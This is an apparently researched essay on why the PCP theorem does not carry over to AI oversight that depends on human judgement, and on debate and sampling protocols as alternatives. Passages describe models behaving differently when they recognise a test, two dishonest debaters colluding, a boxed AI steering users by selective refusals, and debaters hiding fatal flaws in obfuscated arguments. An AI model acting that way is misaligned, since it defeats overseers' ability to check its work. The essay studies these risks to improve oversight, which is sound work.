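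Dinur and Harsha's decodable PCPs also let the verifier recover a chosen symbol of the original certificate, such as the colour of one vertex in a graph, from a few positions of the encoded string. For any string a prover might write, there is a short list of valid certificates, and when the symbol is chosen at random, the verifier has only a small chance of returning a value that matches none of them. The list is necessary because a string can partly agree with several certificates at once when the soundness error is very low.

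Sometimes a verifier needs to know that the prover has a certificate, not just that the claim is true. Suppose a website stores a 256-bit fingerprint of each user's password, and a visitor claims that "some string has this fingerprint". There are infinitely many strings and only 2²⁵⁶ fingerprints, so the claim is almost certainly true whoever makes it. The website needs to know that the visitor has such a string. Cryptographers call a system a proof of knowledge if there is a procedure that could extract a full certificate from any prover that passes often enough. Soundness alone doesn't guarantee this property, so it needs a separate proof.

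### A guarantee for every false claim

The soundness guarantee is still much stronger than most guarantees for software or AI systems, because it holds for each false claim separately, even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Similarly, Rabin's theorem about his primality test holds for each composite number, not just on average over a range of numbers, and he concluded that there are "no n's on which the algorithm behaves poorly".

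OpenSSL's 1 in 16 shows what can go wrong without this. The library's documented error, below 1 in 2⁸⁰, came from a theorem about numbers chosen at random, most of which fail Rabin's test for nearly every draw. A couple of draws are therefore enough for large random numbers, and the library used fewer draws as the numbers got longer. Albrecht and colleagues looked for composites that pass as often as possible, which is on a quarter of draws, so the chance of passing two draws is 1 in 16. The documented figure was right for numbers the software generated itself, but too low by a factor of about 10²³ for numbers chosen by an attacker. To reach 1 in 2⁸⁰ against an attacker, the library would have needed at least 40 draws.

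Even a guarantee that holds for every input depends on the verifier's coin tosses being random. GNU GMP, another library in the same study, started its random-number generator from the same state every time, so its draws depended only on the number it was testing. Albrecht and colleagues constructed a composite that always passed with up to 15 draws, the minimum that GMP recommended. This doesn't contradict Rabin's theorem, which assumes random draws.

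Tests of AI models usually resemble the random-number setting. Suppose a developer gives a model 3,000 randomly chosen tasks and finds no failures. The developer can say with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than about 0.1% of tasks drawn in the same way. This bound is useful if users bring similar tasks, but it does not apply when an attacker picks the task or when the model recognises a test and behaves differently during it.

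A PCP verifier chooses the distribution from which it samples positions in the proof, and every false claim fails often on that distribution. More testing can't give a developer the same guarantee about a model's behaviour, because the developer chooses the test tasks but not what the model will face afterwards.

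## Why the theorem fails when the checks depend on human judgement

In the examples so far, the verifier could finish the check alone by looking up a few bits, doing some arithmetic and comparing the results. Now suppose an AI system drafts a contract of 1,000 clauses and claims that the company's lawyer would accept every one. To check this claim, the verifier shows the lawyer each clause and rejects the contract if the lawyer objects to any of them. This procedure depends on the lawyer's judgement, which nobody can write as code.

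Nobody had stated the claim about choosing a fridge precisely, but the claim about the lawyer is precise if the lawyer always gives the same answer to the same clause. The PCP theorem still doesn't cover it, and theorists have proved that no encoding can extend the theorem to every claim of this kind.

### A person as an oracle

Theorists model the lawyer as an oracle, a black box that answers a yes-or-no question in one step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use an oracle for human judgement and for anything else a program can't compute on its own, such as search results, camera readings or the output of outside software.

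Many tasks mix ordinary code with questions to an oracle. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a blog post about the same research, describes a researcher who asks an AI system to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. Code can do the statistics, but the researcher also wants studies with clear methodological flaws left out, and that takes an expert's judgement on each study.

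The prover and the verifier can both consult the oracle, but the prover is a model that predicts what a person would say from what it learned in training, whereas the verifier's questions have to be put to a real person. A useful protocol therefore keeps the verifier's questions to a minimum, and the number of questions the prover asks matters much less.

### The step that has no equation

The proof of the PCP theorem turns the checking program into equations. If x and y are bits, "x and y" equals xy, and "x or y" equals 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). Each equation involves only a few values, so the verifier can test it locally. The equations can also be evaluated at numbers other than 0 and 1, so at x = 5 and y = 7, xy is 35. The error-spreading code depends on these extra values, which make up most of the encoded proof.

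The step "the lawyer accepts this clause" has no such equation. The verifier would also need the lawyer's answer for a clause whose bits are 5 and 7, but bits can only be 0 or 1, so there is no such clause to show the lawyer. In the earlier sum-check example, the verifier finished by computing g(10, 5) = 70 from a formula. If g(x, y) had been a person's answer to a two-bit question, the verifier would have had to ask the question whose bits are 10 and 5, which doesn't exist.

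If the questions are very short, the verifier can turn a lawyer's judgements into a polynomial. There are only four possible two-bit questions, so the lawyer could answer them all, and exactly one polynomial of degree at most one in each variable fits the answers. The verifier could then compute that polynomial at any point. But a clause of 125 characters takes about 1,000 bits, so the polynomial would depend on the lawyer's answers to all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible clauses.

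To use a PCP, the prover and the verifier need a program that computes the lawyer's judgement. The lawyer's brain presumably carries out a computation, so such a program exists, but they don't have it. A company could train a model to imitate the lawyer, and since that model is a program, a PCP could show that it accepts every clause. The proof wouldn't show that the lawyer would accept them too. If the company then trains the drafting system to satisfy the model, the system may produce clauses on which the model and the lawyer disagree.

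### A certificate without a PCP

The missing equation rules out only the usual proof, but a simple counting argument shows that no proof can avoid the problem in general. The argument uses a computation that Chiesa and colleagues describe in terms of drug discovery.

Suppose each possible molecule has a label of 100 bits, and a laboratory can run 100 tests on any molecule. The laboratory is the oracle, which takes a label and a test number and returns pass or fail. The prover claims that some molecule passes every test. If the claim is true, the molecule's label is a certificate, because the verifier can read the 100 bits and order all 100 tests.

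Suppose such claims also have a PCP verifier that tosses 20 coins, reads three bits of an encoded proof and calls for at most 1,000 tests.

1. Start with a laboratory in which every molecule fails every test, so the claim is false.
2. The coins have about a million possible outcomes and the three bits have eight possible patterns. Across all these cases, the verifier orders fewer than 10 billion tests.
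3. There are about 10³⁰ molecules, so there are many that the verifier never tests, whatever its coins and whatever the proof. Pick one of them.
4. Change the laboratory so that this molecule passes every test. The claim is now true, so by completeness there is a proof that the verifier always accepts.
5. Give the same proof to the verifier with the original laboratory. The verifier never asks about the chosen molecule, so it gets the same answers and accepts. But here the claim is false.

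The verifier therefore accepts a false claim with probability 1. Larger constants don't help, because a PCP verifier can reach only polynomially many tests, while the number of molecules grows exponentially with label length. One oracle can defeat every verifier if its designer builds in a counterexample like this for each verifier at a different label length.

A claim can have a short certificate that anyone with access to the laboratory, which acts as an oracle, can check in full, and still have no PCP. The PCP theorem rules this out when the checks use no oracle.

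### What the published results rule out

A result relativises if it stays true when every party has access to the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. The PCP theorem does not relativise, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two 1994 papers for this, one by Chang and colleagues and one by Fortnow. The theorem IP = PSPACE does not relativise either. It says that a single prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true claim in PSPACE. Chang and colleagues showed that this fails with probability one when every party has access to a random oracle, whose answers are chosen by coin tosses and then fixed.

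In 2020, Chiesa and Liu proved limits on PCPs and interactive oracle proofs when oracles are present. These results left open whether cryptography could help, since arguments based on hash trees only need to be sound against provers with limited computing power. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan ruled that out in 2025. According to Chiesa and colleagues, the 2025 proof uses the computation in the molecule example to show that, with a random oracle, no short argument of this kind works for every computation, even if the prover and verifier can interact.

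The prover in the molecule example could send the 100-bit label, but a verifier that sampled the tests would probably miss a single failure. *How to Avoid Debate* explains the impossibility in the same way. If the output depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check every answer.

These results concern methods that must work for every oracle, or for one with random answers, so they leave open whether some claims about human judgement can be verified efficiently. A lawyer's answers are far from random. For example, a lawyer who accepts a clause will usually accept it with a harmless change of wording. A proof system could use a regularity like this, but its designers would have to state which one, and its guarantee would hold only for people whose judgements have that regularity.

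### The rule that results should relativise

The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, has drawn a rule of thumb from these results. *How to Avoid Debate* quotes the team's claim that "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize". The team's reason is that the verifiers in AI oversight are people, who resemble oracles because researchers can ask them questions but can't express them as circuits.

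The team calls the rule only a heuristic, partly because they haven't defined exactly what counts as a result that fails to relativise. Somebody may also find a useful application that breaks the rule, which the team would welcome because techniques that don't relativise are often stronger. The rule is also meant for messy settings where something like a human does the verifying. If a program can do all the checking, other techniques become available.

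Passing the test isn't enough either, because a powerful model may have intuitions that no person shares. Giving the prover and the verifier the same oracle represents human intuition, but the team says a theory needs a second oracle to represent the model's.

The PCP theorem doesn't apply to checking an AI system's work if the correctness of that work depends on somebody's opinion. Anyone who cites the theorem in such a case needs a different theorem or an extra assumption. Researchers have mainly used two kinds of assumption, one about a second AI system and the other about the task.

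### Adding an opponent

In a debate, two provers argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this for AI in 2018 and showed that a polynomial-time judge can use it to decide any problem in PSPACE. Their theorem relativises because the debaters take turns choosing bits and the judge evaluates only the final position. That is an ordinary question that a person can answer, so nobody needs an answer at a point like (10, 5), whose coordinates aren't bits.

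Their debaters had unlimited computing power, which real models don't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore introduced doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater needs only slightly more computing time than the original task. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the simplest version, which would work like this for the contract:

1. Model A writes out the whole checking procedure, including its prediction of the lawyer's answer on every clause.
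2. Model B points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The lawyer judges that step alone. If the step is right, A wins, and if it is wrong, B wins.

If A has hidden a bad clause, an honest B can find it and point it out. If A has made no mistake, any step B picks will be correct. The lawyer needs to make only one judgement, whether the contract has 1,000 clauses or a million. The contract doesn't need an error-spreading code because B has read everything and can choose where the lawyer looks.

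The formal theorem covers any program that takes T steps, uses S units of memory and may consult the oracle. The debaters run in time O(T log T), while the verifier runs in time O(S log T) and asks the oracle only a constant number of questions. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also extend the method to people whose answers vary. One debater predicts how likely each answer is, and if the other disputes a prediction, the verifier puts the same question to people several times to estimate the true probability.

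The guarantee is that an honest A wins against any opponent if the claim is true, and an honest B does if the claim is false. It doesn't apply if both models are dishonest. Suppose clause 417 is bad, A predicts that the lawyer will accept it, and B points to a harmless clause instead. The lawyer sees only the harmless clause and approves it, so A wins.

Training is supposed to prevent this by rewarding B for beating A. But *How to Avoid Debate* points out that this training works only with the right incentives, models of equal ability and one truthful side. Irving and colleagues had already acknowledged that their approach depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. The assumption matters most after training, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues' scheme then uses no human judgement and accepts A's output unless B points out a flaw.

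Debate also requires the model to write out its reasoning in steps that people can judge. The written version may be far longer than the reasoning the model used, and attempts to shorten it run into obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the faulty step.

### Sampling the judgements

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi look for a way to use only one prover. They assume that the computation is ε-robust for some small ε, which means that changing any ε share or less of the oracle's answers leaves the output the same. If later questions depend on earlier answers, the definition allows a changed answer to change the questions that follow it.

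The protocol separates the part that needs a person from the part that doesn't:

1. The prover writes down every question the program puts to the oracle, with the oracle's answer to each.
2. It commits to this list, either with a hash tree or by letting the verifier rewind it.
3. It proves that the program, given the recorded answers, asks exactly these questions and produces the claimed output. This is an ordinary NP statement, because the answers are now just data.
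4. The verifier picks a few entries at random, puts those questions to a real person, and rejects if any answer differs from the recorded one.

Step 3 has to cover the questions as well as the output, because otherwise the prover could record correct answers to easier questions. The protocol works because a robust program can produce a false output only if more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers are wrong. In that case, as with repeated PCP checks, the chance that t random checks all miss the wrong answers is at most (1 − ε)ᵗ.

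If ε is 0.1, 44 checks miss a false output less than 1% of the time, since 0.9⁴⁴ is about 0.0097. The table shows how the number of checks grows as the computation becomes less robust.

| ε | Answers out of 10,000 that can change safely | Checks needed for a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3,000 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 4,603 |

These figures leave out the small chance of error in step 3. The hash-tree version in *How to Avoid Debate* uses 2/ε checks, or 20 when ε is 0.1. Its stated error is at most one half, and the verifier can reduce this by repeating the protocol. Guan and colleagues use rewinding instead, with 18 checks and an error of at most one third per run.

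### An experiment with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Their oracle was a small classifier rather than a person. It took only six non-zero pixels of an image and a candidate digit as input, and output whether it would have predicted that digit. On random sets of six pixels, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time.

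The program queried the oracle with this question for many random sets of pixels from the same image and took a majority vote. The smallest version used 256 questions and the largest used 2²⁶, or about 67 million. At every size, the verifier needed a median of 74 to 80 questions to keep its chance of accepting a false output below one in a trillion. For the largest program, that is about 840,000 times fewer than running the program directly requires.

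The median ε was between 0.30 and 0.32, which corresponds to a vote of roughly 81 to 19. Most tasks are likely to be much less robust than this, partly because Guan and colleagues used only the first 50 images in the test set for which the smallest program accepted the right digit with an ε of at least 1/8.

A majority vote doesn't need a prover. The verifier could estimate the result itself by asking about roughly as many random sets of pixels. With a vote of 81 to 19, the majority among 76 random answers would be wrong less than once in 10 million tries. The protocol becomes useful when a program processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and the MNIST programs did neither.

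The prover took about 60 times as long as simply running the largest programs, but the oracle's answers came from a table that Guan and colleagues had computed in advance, and this overhead would matter less with a slow oracle. The experiment shows that the protocol runs and that the number of questions stays nearly constant as the program grows, but not that any real oversight task is robust.

### "Every clause of this contract is acceptable"

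The contract, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues use to show why oversight matters, is a much harder test. If the lawyer would accept all 1,000 clauses, changing a single answer from yes to no changes the output, so the computation is ε-robust only for ε below 1 in 1,000. A verifier that samples 44 clauses has a 95.6% chance of missing a single bad one.

Robustness also depends on the contract. If 200 of the 1,000 clauses are bad, the correct output is "no" and stays "no" even if 100 answers change, so a few samples would expose a prover that claimed "yes". If only one clause is bad, changing one answer flips the output, and a few samples would probably miss it. A careful drafter with bad intentions would write this second kind of contract. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*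 gives the example of Robert Moses, who used a few key phrases in New York laws to give himself enormous power without the legislators who voted for them noticing.

*How to Avoid Debate* argues that robustness is a natural assumption because people make mistakes, and an output that a few wrong answers can change doesn't mean much. This argument has some force, since a lawyer who wrongly rejects one good clause in 100 would almost never pass a perfect contract of 1,000 clauses. But that is a reason to improve how the lawyer reviews contracts, not to assume robustness, because a single bad clause can still do real damage.

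The paper also suggests making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This would make the contract review less robust. If five lawyers review each clause, there are 5,000 answers, and changing three of them is enough to reverse the verdict on one clause. That is 0.06% of the answers, compared with 0.1% when one lawyer reviewed each clause. Majority votes protect against scattered mistakes, but the prover chooses which answers to falsify and can pick three about the same clause.

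The kind of redundancy that works in a PCP would need questions that each depend on many clauses. The equivalent of the parity code would be to ask whether a random set of 500 clauses contains an odd number of bad ones. A lawyer would have to read all 500 clauses to answer that, whereas a PCP verifier gets the corresponding sum from a formula.

Weakening the claim does work. Suppose the claim is that the lawyer would accept at least 900 of the clauses, and the lawyer would accept 990. Up to 90 answers could then change without affecting the output, and 49 samples would be enough. But the company would learn only that most of the contract was sound, which it could have learned from ordinary sampling without a prover.

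Tasks that combine many small judgements are better candidates. In the caffeine review, misjudging one study out of 200 might barely change the estimated effect, although a single very large study could still decide the result. A medical procedure whose first question determines all the later ones is a poor candidate, because changing that answer can make the rest of the procedure wrong. *How to Avoid Debate* leaves open which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough. Its model also assumes the verifier has a description of the computation, so it doesn't cover tasks that people don't know how to do even in principle.

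### Oracles that do more than answer

Another approach is to assume something about the oracle instead of the computation. *How to Avoid Debate* shows that if the oracle's answers are the values of a low-degree polynomial, the verifier needs to ask it only one question, whether or not the computation is robust. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes its questions and another that encodes the answers. The verifier then checks the two against each other at a random point, using a single call to the oracle. If the prover records even one false answer, the check fails at nearly every point.

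A person can't serve as the oracle, because the oracle has to answer at points that aren't real questions. A database can, because anyone can turn a fixed collection of records into a polynomial in the way described above for two-bit questions. But the verifier then needs a trusted party to compute the polynomial's value at the random point, which in general depends on every record. The method could help someone check an AI system's claims about a large archive, as long as the archive's owner computes that value honestly.

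Chiesa and colleagues assume instead that the oracle signs its answers. A digital signature is a short string that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with a matching public key. A laboratory could sign each test result, or a doctor could sign each judgement. The signed answers become part of the certificate. A program can check the signatures by itself, so the whole claim becomes an NP statement again, and the usual proof systems apply. The verifier must trust the signer to give genuine answers and keep the key secret.

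Signatures reduce the work of whoever checks the claim afterwards, such as an employer or a business partner, but not the work of the person who makes the judgements. Since the prover can't forge a signature, it needs a signed answer for every judgement the program requires. For the contract, the lawyer would have to read and sign all 1,000 clauses.

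## How writers on AI oversight have used the theorem

Most researchers who cite the PCP theorem in work on AI oversight use it to show that a weak verifier can sometimes check a strong prover's claims, and then explain why it doesn't apply directly. Explicit overclaims appear to be rare. Ou's blog post is the clearest case, but even that post uses the theorem only as the opening idea for a proposal about debate.

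### The theorem as motivation

In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite the three-bit version of the theorem and IP = PSPACE as evidence that verifiers with little computing power can judge much stronger provers. But in the next paragraph they say that such methods apply only to tasks with exact mathematical definitions, and that both theorems are "actually false" once a computation can consult a black box such as human judgement.

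OpenAI's alignment team recruited Aaronson partly to find out what such theorems could offer, a question he treats as open. He recalls that debate was the direction that excited the team most.

Other writers use PCPs directly in their constructions. Chiesa and colleagues include a PCP with a constant number of queries among the components of their proofs. This PCP applies to claims about the result of running a known program for at most t steps, which is the kind of claim the theorem covers. The verifier's running time grows with the logarithm of t, so it can check a computation far too long for it to repeat.

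### Debate rests on a different theorem

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the paper that proposed debate for AI, proves its main result without the PCP theorem. Its two-sentence proof shows that debate before a polynomial-time judge can settle any PSPACE question. The proof uses the textbook fact that any such question is equivalent to one about a game: is there a first move such that, whatever the reply, there is a next move, and so on, ending in a position the judge accepts? The judge reads the whole debate rather than sampling parts of it. The judge has less to check because the debate follows one line of argument instead of all of them.

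Their example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. Bob asks her to split the total, and she gives 95 for the numbers up to 500 and 74 for the rest. The second figure should be 73, so Bob picks that half and asks her to split it again. After about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, say 527, which Alice says is prime. The judge checks only that number and finds that it is 17 × 31.

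Bob has to know which half is wrong each time. He can count the primes up to 1,000, but counting the primes up to a 1,000-bit number takes about 2⁵⁰⁰ steps with the best known method. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only".

Later writers have borrowed other parts of complexity theory. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* ranks proposals for aligning AI by the hardest class of problems each can reach. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike argues that evaluating work is easier than producing it, and compares layers of AI assistance to the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes above NP. Near the end of his talk, an audience member brings up the proof of IP = PSPACE. The proof forces a prover that lies once to tell bigger and bigger lies, but only because it turns the problem into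 polynomials. Leike had looked for an analogue that would work on an AI but had not found one.

The forum post *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* comes closest to using such a theorem as written. It proposes confining an untrusted AI so that it can communicate only with a verifier program, asking it formally specified questions, and letting out only the verifier's one-bit verdict. For an NP statement, the AI supplies a certificate, which the program checks and then discards. The proposal hides the certificate from people because an AI that could choose among several valid ones could use the choice to influence them.

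To get a useful design from a boxed AI, people would ask for the alphabetically first of the shortest certificates. Only one certificate fits that description, so the AI can't exploit a choice among valid answers. People can extract it one bit at a time with questions such as "is there a certificate of this length that starts with 0?" When the answer is no, the AI has to prove that no such certificate exists, which is a coNP claim, so the proposal uses interactive proofs.

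This plan avoids the usual misreading because it keeps the formal claim and the automatic verifier. Its author sees the lack of mathematical definitions for the questions people care about as the main obstacle. The AI could also steer its users by refusing to answer selected questions, which the author considers potentially fatal to the plan. The author leaves open how much work the prover must do. A single "no" answer could require work exponential in the length of the design.

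### From encoded proofs to code review

Ou starts from the theorem's guarantee that a small random sample of an encoded proof will reveal errors, and draws from it the idea of having one agent attack another's work instead of asking several agents to vote. For software, one agent writes the code, a second attacks it, and the first defends each point. A person then inspects only the disputes that remain. Ou is "starting to believe" that this "almost directly solves the limited attention problem with theoretical grounding", and ends by asking readers whether it matches their intuition.

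The PCP theorem doesn't lead to debate, because a PCP verifier chooses its positions at random and needs no opponent, whereas a debate judge reads the part an opponent points to. Ou assigns debate to testing the argument as a whole and "PCP-style spot-checking" to testing individual claims, but a PCP verifier doesn't test individual claims. A single query in a parity code can combine thousands of them, and the theorem offers no way to validate one function in an ordinary program by sampling it. Ou also describes debate as "strictly more powerful than NP". That would require PSPACE to be larger than NP, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved.

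Theorists have combined debate with random sampling in probabilistically checkable debates, where two debaters argue over a formal claim and a verifier reads a fixed number of bits from the record. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* cites the main theorem, by Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor, that every PSPACE problem has such a debate of polynomial length, with a verifier that flips O(log n) coins and makes O(1) queries. The first debater can make the verifier accept a true claim with certainty, and the second can keep the chance of accepting a false one below some constant smaller than 1.

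Sampling an ordinary debate wouldn't reliably show who won, because the records of a win and a loss may differ in only a few characters, as in a chess game decided by its last move. Drucker therefore makes the debate stable, meaning that if the claim is false, the second debater can force a record that differs in a constant fraction of its positions from every record that would count as a win for the first.

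Earlier constructions achieved something similar by having each debater repeat all the previous moves at every turn, which would turn 1,000 moves into about 500,000. Drucker's debaters instead use a code designed for two-way conversations over a noisy line. A debater might cheat on the encoding, so the protocol includes a short extra debate about whether a debater encoded their moves correctly.

At the end, the first debater writes a PCP of proximity to show that the judge would accept the record, and the verifier samples both the proof and the record. Such a proof shows only that the record is close to a winning one, which is enough here because in a stable debate no losing record is close to a winning one. The table compares Drucker's construction with Ou's proposal.

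| Condition | Probabilistically checkable debate | Ou's code review |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A formal question in PSPACE | Whether the code is trustworthy, with no formal specification |
| Encoding | The debaters have to use an error-resilient code | Ordinary code and ordinary English |
| Timing | The record is complete before the verifier reads any of it | The coding agent sees each objection before it answers |
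| Chance of error | A bound for every false claim, if the second debater plays well enough | No bound |
| Checker | A program, which the construction needs in the form of a circuit | A person |

Ou's version drops every condition but keeps the opponent, so its reliability depends on how good the opponent is. Suppose a program has ten flaws and the reviewing agent has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. It then has only a 35% chance of finding all ten. The person sees only flaws that remain in dispute, so they never see a flaw that the agent misses, or one that it finds but stops disputing after a plausible but false defence.

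That may still be a good way to review code, since the agent finds nine of the ten flaws on average. It has the merits of a skilled adversarial reviewer, and people can measure them by planting bugs. Ou is also right that soundness in a debate doesn't require every agent to be honest. He or she acknowledges that the trusted human observer is "not a free lunch".

### Could a capable AI make its errors show up everywhere?

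An optimist could accept all the theorem's conditions and still argue that a very capable AI might get around them by learning to write all its arguments in something like the PCP encoding. People already do something similar when they rest a scientific conclusion on many studies, so that dropping any one changes little. A false conclusion would then need many false steps, each plain enough for a person to recognise, so checking a small random sample would catch one.

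The results on oracles don't rule this out, and it would make single-prover protocols such as the one in *How to Avoid Debate* as robust as they need to be. People could protect themselves from a dishonest AI by rejecting any argument that lacks this structure. The optimist's case therefore depends on whether an honest AI can put most of its true conclusions into this form. If it can't, people would have to either reject much of its best work or accept arguments that sampling can't test.

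*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests of AI debate in which people played every role. The debaters argued over physics problems. The researchers wanted judges who could follow an argument but could not solve the problems themselves, so they chose people who had answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong.

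In early versions of the game, a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement and settle on a convenient meaning later. Barnes and Christiano added cross-examination to fix this. When an AI debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater, and the opponent can later question that copy, which has not seen anything said since. The debater must then either settle the details in advance or risk contradicting itself. In the human debates, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement took the copy's place.

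When debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends the class of problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP. It holds debaters to what they have said, but it doesn't make a flaw in their argument easier to find.

Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call these obfuscated arguments. Their simplest example, slightly tidied here, concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two secret primes. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime. Every composite number has a factor between 2 and its square root, inclusive, so the debater splits that range in two and claims that neither part contains a factor.

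One of those two claims is false. The honest debater knows this because a test like Rabin's shows that the number is composite without finding its factors, but would have to find a factor to know which claim is false. If the honest debater guesses and the dishonest one keeps splitting the chosen range in two, there are 1,024 possible ranges after ten rounds, and the debate ends in the range with the false claim about once in 1,024 tries.

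The honest debater can say there must be an error somewhere. But the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest debater's proof that the number is composite, and a judge who doesn't follow the mathematics hears two similar complaints. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, since a judge could learn that the primality test is much simpler than factoring. They could see no such clue in the physics problems. As far as they could tell, someone could construct an argument of this kind for every question they had been studying.

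Honest arguments were also long and fragile. In one pair of examples, the debaters had written about 30 statements on each tree with less than half of the tree expanded, and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single statement to favour the honest side. If an argument depends on 60 independent statements all being true and the judge is 99% sure of each, the judge should be only about 55% sure of the conclusion.

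Barnes and Christiano concluded that people may be able to trust an argument only when a random search would find its flaws. The argument has to be small enough to search, or robust enough that it is correct unless it has many flaws. They believe many important decisions have no such argument. Their evidence comes from one team's debates on one kind of problem, and when a commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the transcripts, the answer was "Not systematically". Still, debaters who were trying to make sound arguments often produced brittle ones, which weighs against the hope that errors will spread by themselves.

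A PCP would defeat the RSA argument without anyone finding the flaw. No valid proof exists that a composite number is prime, so any string the prover offers will fail a constant share of the checks. The dishonest debater succeeds by expanding only the claim under discussion and leaving the claims about the other ranges unproved. Requiring the whole argument at the start prevents this, but it also gives up the hope that made debate attractive, that it could settle questions whose full arguments are too long to write.

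Barnes and Christiano describe the loss in terms of complexity classes. If the debaters have only polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of claims with a polynomial-length proof that a randomised verifier can check in polynomial time. MA is believed to be much smaller than PSPACE and NEXP, and close to NP, the class the PCP theorem describes.

### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

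In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a debate in which the second debater no longer has to locate the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that subclaim. In the last round, a person judges the remaining subclaim. Alice gains if she was right about the direction of Bob's error and loses if she was wrong.

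A single round with simple scoring shows how this deals with obfuscation. Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance. If Alice picks one at random and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Saying that 90% is too high also gives zero. Alice can profit only if she knows things about the subclaims that aren't reflected in Bob's figures. If all ten are true and she knows it, she gains 0.1 every time, so Bob has a reason to raise his estimates when she is honest.

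Bob must produce probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he can do this with somewhat more computing power than Alice, whatever argument she makes. The computing power he needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims. The factor is 2²⁰, or about a million, for ten subclaims and 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, for twenty, so each claim must divide into only a few parts.

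This soundness guarantee limits Alice's average reward over a distribution of questions, whereas a PCP's limits the chance of accepting each false claim. A developer could use the guarantee to train a model, but a person can't use it to judge how far to trust the answer in a single debate. When all the assumptions hold with high enough probability, the theory predicts that at equilibrium Alice answers more than 1 − 4ε of the questions correctly, where ε is the size of the errors her arguments can tolerate. If ε is 1%, she answers more than 96% correctly.

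### Which arguments are stable

An honest Alice must also be able to win, which requires her argument to be stable. Stability differs from Drucker's property but serves a similar purpose. An argument is (ε, ρ)-stable if changing the probability of every subclaim by less than ε changes the probability of the main claim by less than ρε, where ρ is below 1. Errors therefore shrink between the subclaims and the main claim. The main theorem sets ρ to one half.

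A chain of necessary steps fails this test. Suppose the main claim needs ten subclaims and all ten are true. If Bob gives each of them 99% instead of 100%, the probability of the main claim falls by nearly 10 points, to about 90%, while stability allows a change of only half a point. A dishonest Bob can therefore rate the main claim at 50% and each subclaim at 93.3%, and his figures agree, because 0.933¹⁰ is about 0.5. Alice can then catch him only in an error of 6.7 points on a subclaim. With 100 necessary subclaims, the error would be 0.7 points. Bob's error shrinks each time the debate moves down a level, whereas in the sum-check protocol a false claim almost always leads to another plainly false one.

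Suppose instead that Alice has nine pieces of evidence, and any five of them would establish the claim. If Bob assigns each one a probability of 99%, the probability of the claim falls by about one part in 80 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that majority votes can always make an argument stable in a similar way, if each of its basic claims has enough independent evidence. But nine studies that use the same faulty data set are really one piece of evidence. If stability comes from voting, safety depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol doesn't check.

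They also apply the idea to code. Alice would have to supply reliable tests that together make it likely the program works, even if Bob doubts any single test. If she has written tangled code whose bugs neither side can find, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she won't be able to show that he is wrong. She would also lose with a sound program if its test coverage were poor. Their argument is close to Ou's review, but they state the assumption it leaves out.

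The second debater also has to know what the first one knows. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a forum summary of the work, a commenter asks what happens if Alice, the first debater, knows where the flaw is and Bob, the second, doesn't. Irving replies that the theory assumes the same or similar models on both sides, and that a stronger Alice could make arguments Bob can't defend against.

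Barnes praises the mathematics in the same discussion, but doesn't think the result should be a "substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She says the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the original post, and that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can add up, including a proof that needs every step to be correct. Jacob Pfau suggests that the result might matter more than she allows, since it shows that obfuscation threatens only an honest debater's ability to win. Barnes answers that she had always thought so, because a judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

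I find her reply persuasive about the optimist's case, since that case needs honest arguments to win and not merely bad ones to lose.

 Brown-Cohen and Irving themselves write that their result leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

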